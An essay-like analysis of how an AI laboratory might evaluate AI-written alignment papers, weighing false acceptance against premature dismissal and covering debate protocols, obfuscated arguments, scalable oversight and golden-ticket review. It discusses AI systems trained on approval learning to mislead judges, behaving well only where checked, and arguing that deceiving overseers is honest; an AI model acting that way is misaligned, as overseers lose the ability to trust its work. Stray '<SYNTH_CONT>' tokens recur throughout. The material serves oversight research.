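The critique makes the experiment much weaker evidence about ordinary training, where a judge can usually look things up. Conceptual work is closer to the faulty setup, because the reader of paper 412 has no story to check it against. But when Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and restored the faults, the model did not become less accurate as its reward rose, although it learned very little. So it remains uncertain how readily an AI learns to mislead a judge who can't check its answers.

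Wei Dai, who fears that training may destroy an AI's philosophical skill, is also wary of new ideas. In another online discussion, someone described an optimistic plan for using AI to make science and philosophy better at correcting themselves. Dai replied that he had too few details to judge it, so he was relying on his usual scepticism about untested ideas in philosophy and AI safety and would discount the plan until he saw a reasonably detailed write-up. He said that many such ideas don't work out and that people tend to be overconfident about their own.

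A person's detailed write-up is reasonable evidence that an idea works, because writing up a plan takes effort and the author often finds its flaws along the way. An AI can produce a detailed write-up of almost anything in a few minutes, so its write-up is much weaker evidence.

### Counting the two mistakes

Suppose that 10 of the laboratory's 1,000 papers are real advances. A strict reader keeps 50% of the advances and 5% of the other papers. A lenient reader keeps 80% of the advances and 15% of the others. (All the numbers are invented.)

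| | Strict reader | Lenient reader |
|---|---|---|
| Advances kept (of 10) | 5 | 8 |
| Other papers kept (of 990) | about 50 | about 149 |
| Share of kept papers that are advances | 9% | 5% |

The lenient reader finds three more advances and credits 99 more bad papers. Leniency is therefore better only if missing an advance does more than 33 times as much harm as crediting a bad paper. If following up a kept paper takes one researcher two weeks, the 99 extra papers take almost four years of work, and each of the three extra advances has to be worth more than 66 weeks of work. A good new account of honesty might easily be worth that to a laboratory. But if the laboratory acts on every paper it keeps, 99 extra mistakes could be a disaster.

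The figure of 33 depends heavily on how many advances the pile contains. The next table varies the number of advances and keeps both readers the same.

| Advances per 1,000 papers | Extra advances from leniency | Extra false credits | Leniency pays if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 100 | 333 false credits |
| 10 | 3 | 99 | 33 false credits |
| 50 | 15 | 95 | 6.3 false credits |
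| 100 | 30 | 90 | 3 false credits |
| 250 | 75 | 75 | 1 false credit |

Dai's scepticism belongs near the top of this table. If AI systems become better philosophers than people are, as Bentham's Bulldog expects, a laboratory will move down the table, and a level of strictness that was sensible in 2026 would make it miss too many advances. Nobody has measured where current systems fall in the table, so a laboratory can't yet use it to set policy.

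In this example, strictness at least improves the mix of papers that the laboratory keeps, but it may not if the AI has learned to please its readers. Suppose the pile holds 10 sound papers that look odd and 30 unsound ones that look polished because of training. A lenient reader who keeps 20% of the odd papers and 80% of the polished ones ends up with 2 sound papers and 24 unsound. A stricter reader who keeps 5% and 60% ends up with, on average, half a sound paper and 18 unsound. The stricter reader credits fewer unsound papers, but the sound share of what they keep falls from about 8% to 3%. Strictness improves the mix only while papers that make a better impression are still better papers, and the argument from training pressure gives a reason to doubt that they will be.

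### A rule for one paper

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single decision. Call the cost of a false acceptance A and the cost of a false rejection R, and let p be the probability that the paper is sound and valuable. If staff credit the paper, they are wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)A. If they reject it, the expected cost is pR. Crediting is cheaper when pR is greater than (1 − p)A, which works out as

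p > A/(A + R).

| Costs | Credit the paper if its chance of being sound exceeds |
|---|---|
| A false rejection costs 33 times as much | 2.9% |
| A false rejection costs 10 times as much | 9% |
| The two cost the same | 50% |
| A false acceptance costs 10 times as much | 91% |
| A false acceptance costs 1,000 times as much | 99.9% |

The first row matches the earlier example. The lenient reader keeps 102 papers that the strict reader rejects, and three of them (2.9%) are advances.

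Unlike a fixed bar on estimated merit, the cost rule can treat an unfamiliar paper differently from a familiar one with the same estimate. The careful reader's best estimate of paper 412, which was unfamiliar, fell below the bar, but the paper still had a 25% chance of clearing it, compared with 9% for a familiar paper with the same estimate. The laboratory should therefore credit paper 412 if a miss is more than three times as bad as a false credit. For the familiar paper, a miss would have to be about ten times as bad.

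The rule works only if p is estimated accurately, and persuasive writing makes that harder. A paper that convinces the lenient reader has about a 5% chance of being an advance. If approval training raised the share of bad papers that convince this reader from 15% to 40%, that chance would fall to 2%, below the 2.9% threshold, but the reader would feel just as convinced.

The loss from crediting an unsound idea depends on what "crediting" it involves. The loss is small if staff only spend a fortnight developing the paper, and enormous if they rely on the paper in a safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues make a very strong argument about the second use, but it applies much less to the first.

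### What a missed advance costs

R is harder to estimate than A, because nobody sees the benefit of an idea that the laboratory rejected.

Missing a sound idea does little harm if the AI will have the same idea again. Suppose the idea turns up in four batches of papers, and each time a fresh reader has an independent 50% chance of keeping it. The chance that all four reject it is about 6%. For an excellent but unfamiliar paper, which the careful reader kept only 7% of the time, the chance is about 75%. It will be higher still if all the readers lack the same concept, and approval training may stop the AI from proposing the idea at all. Repeated proposals therefore protect an idea well against tired or careless readers, but much less against premature dismissal.

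Missing an advance also does less harm if a better judge comes along later. The laboratory then loses the time in between, as geneticists lost some of the eight years between Avery's experiment and the one by Hershey and Chase. The delay matters more if something irreversible happens in the meantime. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, the laboratory settles each safety assessment before it deploys the next agent, so an insight that arrives two agents later can't correct assessments the laboratory has already relied on. Dai similarly says that people can probably recover from bad economic policies, but he worries more about a future technology that would let people lock in their present values permanently.

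The number of judges also matters. A scientist whose manuscript is rejected by one journal can send it to another. If five readers independently judged an excellent unfamiliar paper and any one of them could save it, its chance of acceptance would rise from 7% with one reader to 30%. When a single reward model scores every paper, there is no second opinion. Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents trained against the same reward model will inherit its biases, and that human reviewers also share biases. Their concern is bad work that every reviewer passes, but shared biases would also make every reviewer reject the same good work.

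The harm done by rejecting a sound alignment idea may depend most on what the laboratory does when it has no solution. If it stops and waits, the rejection causes a delay, perhaps a long one. If competitors or investors push it to deploy the next agent anyway, rejecting the idea that would have made the agent safe could be as bad as believing a false one. The argument for strictness tends to rely on the assumption that the laboratory will wait.

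Some rejected ideas are warnings, and wrongly rejecting a warning means wrongly trusting whatever it warned about. Paper 412 may be one of these. Suppose the laboratory tests honesty by checking what a single copy of its AI tells a single person. If honesty depends on what thousands of copies together lead people to believe, the AI can pass every test and still mislead a town. A reader who rejects paper 412 will go on trusting those tests. Here A is the effort of running some extra tests on many copies at once, and R is an overconfident safety assessment. Anyone who thinks safety assessments should be strict should want paper 412 to get a careful hearing.

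A laboratory can't justify investigating every flaw an AI alleges, because an AI could present almost any strange idea as a warning and the laboratory would never finish an assessment.

### When nobody tests the idea again

In *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied how a community can permanently lose a good idea even though everyone in it reasons well. He simulated scientists who learn from their own results and those of their colleagues. They are much like doctors choosing between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one, whose rate they don't. Each doctor uses whichever treatment seems better, sees how the patients do, hears about some other doctors' patients, and updates their opinion. If all the doctors come to think the new treatment is worse, they stop using it, so they get no further results that could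 correct them.

A single round with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose the old treatment cures 50% of patients and the new one cures 55%. Ten doctors each give the new treatment to ten patients, and drop it if fewer than half recover. Each doctor has about a 26% chance of dropping it. If the doctors never compare notes, two or three of them will probably drop it, but the chance that all ten do is less than one in half a million. If they pool their results, they all drop it whenever fewer than 50 of the 100 patients recover, which happens about 13% of the time. Pooling makes each doctor less likely to drop the better treatment, but it makes it much more likely that all ten do, leaving no one to collect the results that could correct the mistake.

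Zollman found that in some circumstances a community is more reliable when its members know less about one another's results. Such a community also takes longer to reach a conclusion, which is a serious drawback when there is a deadline.

In 2010 Zollman applied the model to stomach ulcers. Doctors had once suspected bacteria as well as acid. In the 1950s the American doctor Eddy Palmer looked for bacteria in more than a thousand stomach samples and reported none, and doctors settled on acid. A Greek physician was fined for treating ulcers with antibiotics. When Robin Warren and Barry Marshall correctly argued in the 1980s that bacteria were to blame, a conference that accepted most submissions rejected their paper. Zollman suggested that somebody would have kept testing the bacterial explanation if Palmer's result had spread more slowly, or if a few stubborn researchers had stuck to each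 side. Later work on the medical literature suggests that doctors had largely given up on bacteria before Palmer published, so the history may fit the model less well than it first seemed to.

Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, showed that the model's benefit from sharing less disappears under many other settings, and they call reducing contact between scientists "a robustly poor recommendation". According to a summary quoted in the blog post *What is the Zollman effect?* (2020), they found the effect only for problems where it is hard to tell which option is better. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* points out that anything that keeps several approaches alive can also delay agreement on a theory that works.

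These objections concern Zollman's advice about sharing results. The trap itself requires only that people stop testing ideas they no longer believe. A laboratory that rejects paper 412 meets this condition, because it never asks for the follow-up papers that would test the idea. Conceptual questions are probably also hard in the relevant sense, since a reader learns only a little from each argument. But Zollman's doctors get results that are right on average, so enough patients would always reveal the better treatment, whereas arguments about honesty may all be wrong in the same direction. In that case, a laboratory could stay wrong even if it kept working on the idea.

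### The crank's defence

People whose theories are rejected often say they are ahead of their time, and cranks say it as readily as anyone. If a laboratory relaxes its standards for ideas that readers "aren't ready for", it seems to have no way left to reject nonsense.

The objection is right that the claim is worthless as evidence. In the pile of 1,000, the 990 ordinary papers can make it as easily as the 10 advances, so a paper that makes it still has a 1% chance of being an advance. The famous cases are misleading because people remember Avery and the ulcer bacteria, which turned out to be right, but nobody keeps a list of those who compared themselves to Avery and were wrong. If readers responded well to the claim, an AI could learn to put it in every paper.

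Even if the objection is right, strict readers can still make mistakes. The strict reader in the example rejects about 945 papers, five of which are advances. A laboratory can be fairly sure that some rejected papers are advances without having any reason to think that a particular one is. To identify an advance, it needs evidence that turns up more often for sound ideas than for unsound ones.

Who objects to a paper is one source of evidence about whether it is sound. If paper 412 is sound and readers are missing a concept, philosophers who study group responsibility should like it better than engineers do. Crank physics, by contrast, usually gets a worse reception from physicists than from the public. This test fails when an idea is so new that nobody has the right background.

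Another source is a case that readers can judge without the theory. Suppose a company's twenty salespeople each tell customers a different truth about a product, so that a town ends up believing something false. Most people will have an opinion on whether the company misled the town. It counts in paper 412's favour if it gives sensible answers to several such cases that its author did not have in mind, and against it if it needs a new exception each time. It also helps if the paper states in advance what would refute it, because bad theories can often explain any result.

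The way an idea develops is also evidence. Work on a sound proposal tends to produce new findings, as it did with Avery's once chemists looked again at DNA, while work on an unsound one tends to produce more and more defences of it. External evidence is better than any of these signs, where the staff can get it. For example, they could check whether a system of many copies, each of which passes the usual honesty test, leaves people with false beliefs. That wouldn't settle what honesty is, but it would show whether the problem described in paper 412 occurs.

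None of these signs is decisive alone, but together they can be strong evidence. Say sound papers pass a given test 80% of the time and unsound ones pass 10% of the time. A paper that starts with a 1% chance of being sound then has a 7.5% chance after passing one such test, 39% after two and 84% after three. If missing a sound paper does 33 times as much harm as crediting an unsound one, passing one test justifies crediting the paper. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, it takes three. The staff would want many more before including the paper in a safety assessment.

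This calculation holds only if the tests are independent. If one AI wrote the paper, chose the examples and answered the objections, a single clever mistake could get the paper through all three tests, and its chance of being sound might still be close to 7.5%.

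## How can new ideas be judged by more than first impressions?

Checks like these take time, and a laboratory has to choose which papers to check before it knows which are sound. A distinction from the philosopher Larry Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) is useful for making that choice. Laudan separated accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, from pursuing it, which means spending effort to develop it, and he argued that scientists need different grounds for each.

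Laudan judged a scientific approach by the problems it solves, weighted by importance, minus the anomalies and conceptual difficulties it creates. He thought scientists should accept the approach with the best total so far, but could reasonably work on the one improving fastest. Galileo's physics was one of his examples. In its early years it solved far fewer problems than Aristotle's, but it was improving quickly, so a physicist could reasonably work on it before accepting it.

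### Betting on an idea without believing it

With this distinction, the reader of paper 412 can write "probably wrong, give it two weeks" without contradiction. Let p be the chance that the paper is sound, q the chance that the extra work would show it, V the value of a sound account of honesty in weeks of research, and c the number of weeks the work takes. Pursuing the paper is worthwhile if pqV is greater than c. If p is 4%, q is 50%, V is 200 and c is two, the expected return is four weeks of research for two weeks of work. The paper is still 96% likely to be wrong, and nobody should rely on it in a safety assessment.

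Laudan's own rule is hard to apply to a paper that nobody has worked on, because it has no rate of progress yet. The laboratory can get some evidence of progress by spending a little on many papers and more on those that do well. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 papers are sound, and that each stage of work passes 80% of the sound papers and 10% of the others. (These numbers are invented.)

| Stage | Papers examined | Time per paper | Total time | Sound papers left | Other papers left |
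|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 hour | 25 weeks | 8 | 99 |
| 2 | 107 | 1 day | 21 weeks | 6.4 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 16 | 2 weeks | 33 weeks | 5.1 | 1 |

The three stages take about 79 weeks of one person's time, while spending two weeks on every paper would take 2,000. The laboratory still loses about half of the sound papers, most of them in the two quick stages, where readers have the least time to learn a missing concept. As with the earlier tests, the stages' errors also have to be independent, and another quick reading by the same engineer would mostly repeat the first verdict.

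Pursuing an idea takes time even when it commits nobody to believing it. Seventy-nine weeks is a lot for a small team, and the people developing paper 412 could be working on something else.

Developing an idea can also spread it. If the AI writes forty follow-up papers, the staff will start using its vocabulary and will have read forty papers arguing one side. In the debates that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, people changed their views more when their partner made more claims, so a long research programme might convince the staff even if it turned up nothing new. The risk is greater for some proposals. If an AI suggested that misleading overseers is honest when it serves their deeper interests, two months of work on that proposal would produce the best available case for deceiving overseers, perhaps in documents that later systems train on. The laboratory could restrict who reads the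 work and keep it out of training data, but it can't treat the work as harmless just because nobody has accepted the conclusion.

Approval training can erase the difference between finding an idea worth pursuing and believing it. If the developers reward a paper for being judged "worth pursuing", the AI learns to write more papers like that one, just as it would if the staff had believed its claims. Staff who want to pursue a paper without endorsing it would have to leave that verdict out of the reward, or reward it separately and less.

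### Letting a score decide

A laboratory can test some ideas without first judging whether they are plausible. Ding and colleagues rank the signals that can verify an AI's research. Formal proof checkers are at the top, followed by tests that a computer can run and measurements of the physical world. Human judgement and the opinion of another model are near the bottom.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used tests to judge AI ideas about alignment. Working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, they picked ten common failures, such as sycophancy, deception and complying with disguised harmful requests, and asked AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to train each one out of a small open model.

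Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent could propose a training method and test it without a person first having to find the idea promising. It wrote a short paper about the method before seeing any results, then trained the small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks. AI monitors could block a method that broke the rules, for instance by using benchmark data, or that didn't match its description.

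For each benchmark, the team calculated the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved, which is (new score − old score)/(1 − old score). A model that went from 0.5 to 0.8 would get 0.6. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n values. If a method gets 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05 on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.42 but the geometric mean is 0.26, so a method can't easily make up for a near-failure on one benchmark by doing well on the others.

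On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on an extra benchmark that the agents never saw. The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had all published on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The team doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts.

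The agents mostly proposed familiar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic approach, and for power seeking 95% did. So the team ran two more searches in which another model blocked any proposal it didn't find surprising enough, which is roughly the reverse of premature dismissal. The winning methods did as well as the earlier ones or better on the benchmarks. In separate conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the surprising method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. A laboratory can reasonably demand surprising ideas when it can test afterwards which ones are good.

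A result is only as reliable as the test that produced it. When the team scored one group of agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hiding instructions in data that a model reads), the winner achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others.

Paper 412 shows a deeper limit of judging ideas by benchmarks. The study counts a model as deceptive when it states something it knows to be false, but the copies in paper 412 never do that. A method that stopped thousands of copies from misleading a town would not improve the score on such a benchmark. Testing the method would require a new benchmark, which someone would write only if paper 412 already seemed worth the trouble. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure has no benchmark, and that their results may not carry over to research that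 is hard to supervise.

### What a proof leaves open

Mathematicians have the strongest external check, and in October 2026 they faced a pile of work much like the laboratory's. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems, written largely by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

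First impressions were often terrible. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told a reporter that he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". The same mathematician asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results, and it called the result a serious hallucination.

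Nobody has shown that these papers are sound, so they aren't confirmed false rejections. Some of the suspicion was justified. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had broken the main argument of one and spread to two others, and OpenAI corrected 14 more. But Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable. If he is right, an editor who judged them by readability would have rejected much correct mathematics. A Lean proof protects a paper from this kind of rejection because Lean checks every step of the argument, however hard it is to read.

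Even with this check, someone still has to judge whether the statement in the code matches the one in the paper, because the computer confirms only that the code proves the statement written in the code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof accompanying an earlier OpenAI result, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, doesn't match the published paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

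A proof doesn't establish that a result is new. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results as solving or making substantial progress on long-standing problems. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

A correct, new theorem can still be unimportant. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the 722 manuscripts in his own area, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In September, 25 leading mathematicians had written in an open letter, quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. So even in mathematics, judging significance is conceptual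 work that somebody has to do by reading and thinking. In *Slopocalypse*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit describes scrolling through long lists of the papers and then realising he had seen only a fraction of them. Readers in that position will give most papers less than twenty minutes.

The staff could partly prove paper 412's claim. Suppose there are ten true facts about a bridge, six reassuring and four alarming, and the alarming ones matter more. If every copy passes on only the reassuring facts, the proof checker Lean could verify that the town will overestimate the bridge's safety. Nobody would dispute this theorem, which follows easily from the set-up. But Lean can't settle the objection from the reader who wrote "changes the subject", which is about whether what went wrong is a matter of honesty.

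### Judging the author along with the paper

When readers can't judge a piece of work, they often judge its source. Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. Someone checking the accuracy of a string theory textbook could try to follow the equations, or could look at its authors' reputations and how other physicists reviewed it. Most people do some of both. His example is a detective who believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and this suspect probably couldn't have invented it. The same alibi would prove very little if it came from a superintelligence, which probably could.

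In the model of the careful reader, the reader expects an unfamiliar paper to have a merit of 0 on average, and expects more if it comes from a good source.

| Average merit the reader expects from this AI | Impression needed | Excellent unfamiliar papers kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 31% |
| 1 | 1 | 69% |

An author's reputation, good or bad, matters most for unfamiliar papers. Misplaced trust in the author is dangerous. If the reader expects an average of 0.5 and the true average is 0, the staff will keep about 90 of 1,000 unfamiliar papers instead of 13, and about six in ten of those 90 will fall below the bar.

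An AI has to earn people's trust on work they can check. Carlsmith suggests training an AI on physics problems of difficulty 1 and testing it on difficulty 2, as evidence of how well it would do at difficulty 3, which nobody can grade. He also hopes for tools that reveal what an AI is trying to do, since one that is trying its hardest to help deserves more trust than one that is trying to please. Neither kind of evidence is reliable if the AI is deliberately behaving well only where people can check.

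Bentham's Bulldog describes a bolder version that he credits to Carl Shulman, who has written about the future of AI. Developers would build several superintelligent AI systems with different rules for forming beliefs, such as giving intuitions more weight or preferring simple theories. They would see which rules work best in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask the most successful systems about philosophy. If one of those systems endorsed paper 412, the staff would have a reason to take it seriously even if they didn't understand it.

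The weak point, as Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges, is the step from questions whose answers can be checked to those whose answers can't. Success in physics may come mostly from finding simple theories that fit the data, while a good answer in ethics may depend on having the right intuitions. Skill in philosophy could still follow from general skill at reasoning, and he finds it hard to think of a better source of assurance.

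He also proposes an "escalating ladder", in which philosophers grade AI systems, developers use the grades to build better ones, and those systems grade the next generation. The plan relies on people recognizing better philosophy than they can write. They often can, just as many readers can tell that a book is brilliant without being able to write it, but they fail to when they dismiss a sound new idea prematurely. If the philosophers rejected paper 412, the systems built from their grades would have the same blind spot, and the graders' agreement with one another would look like confirmation. An AI's track record in philosophy is therefore useful only if it doesn't consist of the verdicts in doubt.

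### Testing the judges

Carlsmith also suggests testing the judges and the help they receive. He is interested in scalable oversight, which uses AI assistance to let people judge work they couldn't judge alone. Bowkis and colleagues doubt how much it will help with fuzzy alignment questions.

In one test, developers keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other specialities, who can't judge string theory well, then use the AI to try to arrive at those results. If they succeed, the AI has helped non-experts recognize correct ideas that they couldn't judge well alone. In another test, researchers plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who don't notice them, and see whether those people catch more of the mistakes with AI help.

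Planting mistakes tests whether help makes readers less likely to accept flawed arguments. A reader could score perfectly by rejecting every argument, so the laboratory would also need to include sound arguments that readers tend to reject at first. Collecting enough of these would be hard, because someone has to know that they are sound. Narrower questions on which analytic philosophers tend to agree, such as whether an objection is forceful, might provide enough examples to start with, though these would be less unsettling than paper 412.

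### Completeness and soundness in AI debate

The best-developed form of AI assistance is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, usually a person, decides who won. Researchers describe its reliability with two terms borrowed from the theory of computation. A debate method is complete if a debater defending a true claim can get the judge to accept it, whatever the opponent does. It is sound if an honest opponent can always stop a false claim from being accepted. (Both usually allow a small chance of error.)

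Premature dismissal is a failure of completeness, in which the defender of a sound idea can't convince the judge. Crediting an unsound paper is a failure of soundness. A judge can easily get one property by giving up the other. For example, a judge who rejects everything never accepts a false claim.

The original hope for debate was that it could settle an argument too long for the judge to read. One AI breaks its claim into smaller claims, the opponent attacks the weakest, and the first AI breaks that one down too, until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to check. If the original claim is false, at least one of the smaller claims must be false, and an honest opponent can lead the judge to it.

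In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described how debate can fail. A dishonest debater can make a long argument without knowing where its mistake is, and the honest opponent may not be able to find it either. Suppose one step in a 100-step argument is wrong. The opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false, but if every step looks fine and the opponent can challenge only one, a guess has a 1% chance of finding the mistake.

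The opponent can honestly tell the judge only that "something in here is wrong, but I can't find it". An opponent facing a sound argument of 100 steps could make the same complaint. If the judge accepts long arguments whenever nobody finds a flaw, obfuscated ones will get through, but if the judge rejects them all, a true idea that needs a long argument can never win. Someone who read a long defence of paper 412, found no error and still didn't believe it would be in the same position.

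Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) proposed a form of debate between two AIs in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI, the prover, breaks the claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each smaller claim is to be true, rather than find a flaw. The prover can then pick an estimate it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim.

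Suppose the estimator gives each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%, so the judge doesn't accept the conclusion. A dishonest prover that doesn't know which step is wrong has no basis for choosing an estimate to challenge, so it can no longer win with an argument whose mistake nobody can find.

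Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that under this method an honest debater can win using about as much computing power as its opponent. Under the earlier methods, an honest debater might have to solve a practically impossible problem. The proof assumes that the judge is right about the smallest claims and that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion.

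The second condition matters most for unfamiliar ideas. Suppose all 100 steps are true and every one is needed. An estimator who gives each step a 99% chance is nearly right about every step, so the prover has almost nothing to challenge, but the conclusion still gets only a 37% chance. Suppose instead that the same idea rests on ten separate arguments, any one of which would be enough, and the estimator gives each a 60% chance. The chance that at least one works is 99.99%, and lowering each estimate to 59% barely changes it. The guarantee covers true claims with the second kind of support, but a sound idea that depends on a long chain of reasoning can still lose.

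The first condition is even harder to meet for paper 412. A debate about it would probably come down to a small question such as "can a group mislead people when no member says anything false?" A judge who lacks the concept may get that question wrong too. Carlsmith similarly doubts whether a crowd of untrained people could evaluate new work in string theory, no matter how finely the work was divided or how long AI systems debated it in front of them. The proof also assumes that players follow their best strategies, which AI systems in training may not find.

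### Teaching the judge

If the judge lacks a concept, someone could try to teach it. Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025). AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. They wanted to know whether it had ideas that top players lacked and could learn.

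AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. Researchers compared the numbers along the line of play it preferred with those along worse lines it had considered, and treated any consistent difference as a candidate concept. They then filtered for concepts that were teachable and new. To test teachability, they gave example positions to a weaker version of AlphaZero and checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions that involved the same concept. To test novelty, they compared how well patterns from human games and patterns from AlphaZero's own games could account for the concept.

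Four leading grandmasters attempted puzzles built from AlphaZero's chess concepts, studied its moves and calculations for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles built from the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the second set than in the first.

The result is encouraging, but the evidence is slight. If the teaching did nothing, and each player was equally likely to get better or worse, all four would still improve about one time in sixteen. The study also had no comparison group who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles.

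The teaching method is more interesting than the size of the gain, because the players learned from examples, without anyone putting the concepts into words. The main developer of KataGo doubted that anyone could usefully explain the intuition behind Move 37 in words, but examples may convey what explanations can't. The staff could try this with paper 412 by working through ten cases before reading its argument, starting with the salespeople who each tell customers a different truth.

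The grandmasters, like the Go players, could rely on a program's winning record, but the staff can't. When staff come to agree with paper 412 after ten cases chosen by the AI that wrote it, they may have learned a concept, or the AI may merely have persuaded them. The two probably feel alike to the staff.

Carlsmith's flawed arguments could help separate them. Suppose the staff judge equal numbers of sound and subtly flawed papers, all unfamiliar, before and after an AI teaches them how to read each one. (The numbers are invented.)

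| | Sound papers accepted | Flawed papers accepted | Share of accepted papers that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before teaching | 10% | 5% | 67% |
| After teaching, if it works | 60% | 6% | 91% |
| After teaching, if it only persuades | 60% | 30% | 67% |

In each of the last two rows, the staff accept six times as many sound papers as before. A laboratory that counted only the ideas rescued by its teaching couldn't tell the two rows apart.

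### Letting one enthusiast decide

It may be easier to find a reader who already knows the concept. Someone on a large enough panel may see the point of paper 412 at once, but under most voting rules the others will outvote that person.

Some research funders have changed how they judge unorthodox proposals. In the Villum Foundation's Villum Experiment programme in Denmark, reviewers don't know who the applicants are, and each reviewer has a "golden ticket" that can fund one proposal even if the rest of the panel disagrees. Thomas Sinkjær, then the foundation's director of science, described the programme in *Fund ideas, not pedigree, to find fresh insight* (2018).

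The careful-reader model shows when such a rule helps. Suppose a panel of five reads an excellent but unfamiliar paper (merit 2) and an average one (merit 0). The engineers' impressions are noisy (d = 2), but a philosopher who studies group responsibility finds the paper familiar (d = 0.5). Each reader applies the same bar as before.

| Panel and rule | Excellent paper passes | Average paper passes |
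|---|---|---|
| Five engineers, majority needed | 0.3% | almost never |
| Four engineers and a philosopher, majority needed | 2% | almost never |
| Five engineers, one vote enough | about 30% | 3% |
| Four engineers and a philosopher, one vote enough | 95% | 3% |

Adding the philosopher to a panel that votes by majority is nearly useless, and so is using a larger panel of engineers. The large gain comes from including someone who understands the paper and letting that person's vote count on its own. A laboratory that uses the rule should therefore choose readers with backgrounds as different as possible, and give them papers outside their own field only if other readers cover that field.

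The rule also lets in far more weak work. With the philosopher on the panel and only one vote needed, about 160 of every 1,000 unfamiliar papers would pass, compared with about two under majority voting. A persuasive AI makes this worse, since it only has to convince the most easily impressed reader. If an unsound but polished paper has an independent 15% chance of convincing each of five readers, a majority will accept it about 3% of the time, but at least one will accept it 56% of the time.

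Limiting the number of tickets limits the staff's work. If each of five readers may advance one paper from the pile, the staff will follow up on at most five papers, which is ten weeks of work at two weeks each. A limit also makes each reader compare candidates and save the ticket for a paper that seems exceptional. A ticket should authorize only pursuit, in Laudan's sense, such as two weeks of work on paper 412.

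There is little evidence on how well such rules work. In *Catching Outliers* (2021), Andrey Malenko, Ramana Nanda and colleagues found that many leading venture capital firms let a single partner approve an early-stage investment but use something closer to majority voting for later ones. The firms said they did this to catch outliers. This fits the idea that a lone champion is most useful when evidence is scarce and the stakes are limited, but it shows what investors believe, not whether champions pick better investments.

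In *Choose Your Moments* (2023), Richard Carson, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jeffrey Shrader asked biomedical researchers to choose between hypothetical grant proposals. The researchers preferred proposals with high average scores, but they also gave some credit for disagreement among reviewers. Averaging discards that information. A proposal scored 5, 5, 5, 5 and 5 has the same average as one scored 9, 4, 4, 4 and 4, even though one reviewer strongly favored the second.

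Reviewers can also disagree for ordinary reasons, such as a friend on the panel or a generous reader, and a crank's paper can divide a panel as sharply as a brilliant one. The score of 9 becomes more useful if the person who gave it has to write down what the others are missing. The other four can then check whether the explanation changes their minds. An explanation that persuades the sceptics only after they have worked through cases they chose themselves is better evidence than the score.

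## Would keeping rejected ideas and revisiting them later help?

A laboratory with 10,000 AI-written papers and time to develop a few dozen will reject nearly all of them, however it organizes its review panels. Keeping the rejected papers takes almost no effort, and it lets staff rescue an idea if a better-informed reader or a missing piece of evidence turns up. But the papers help only if staff reread them, and if staff keep doing so, somebody will eventually approve almost any idea in them.

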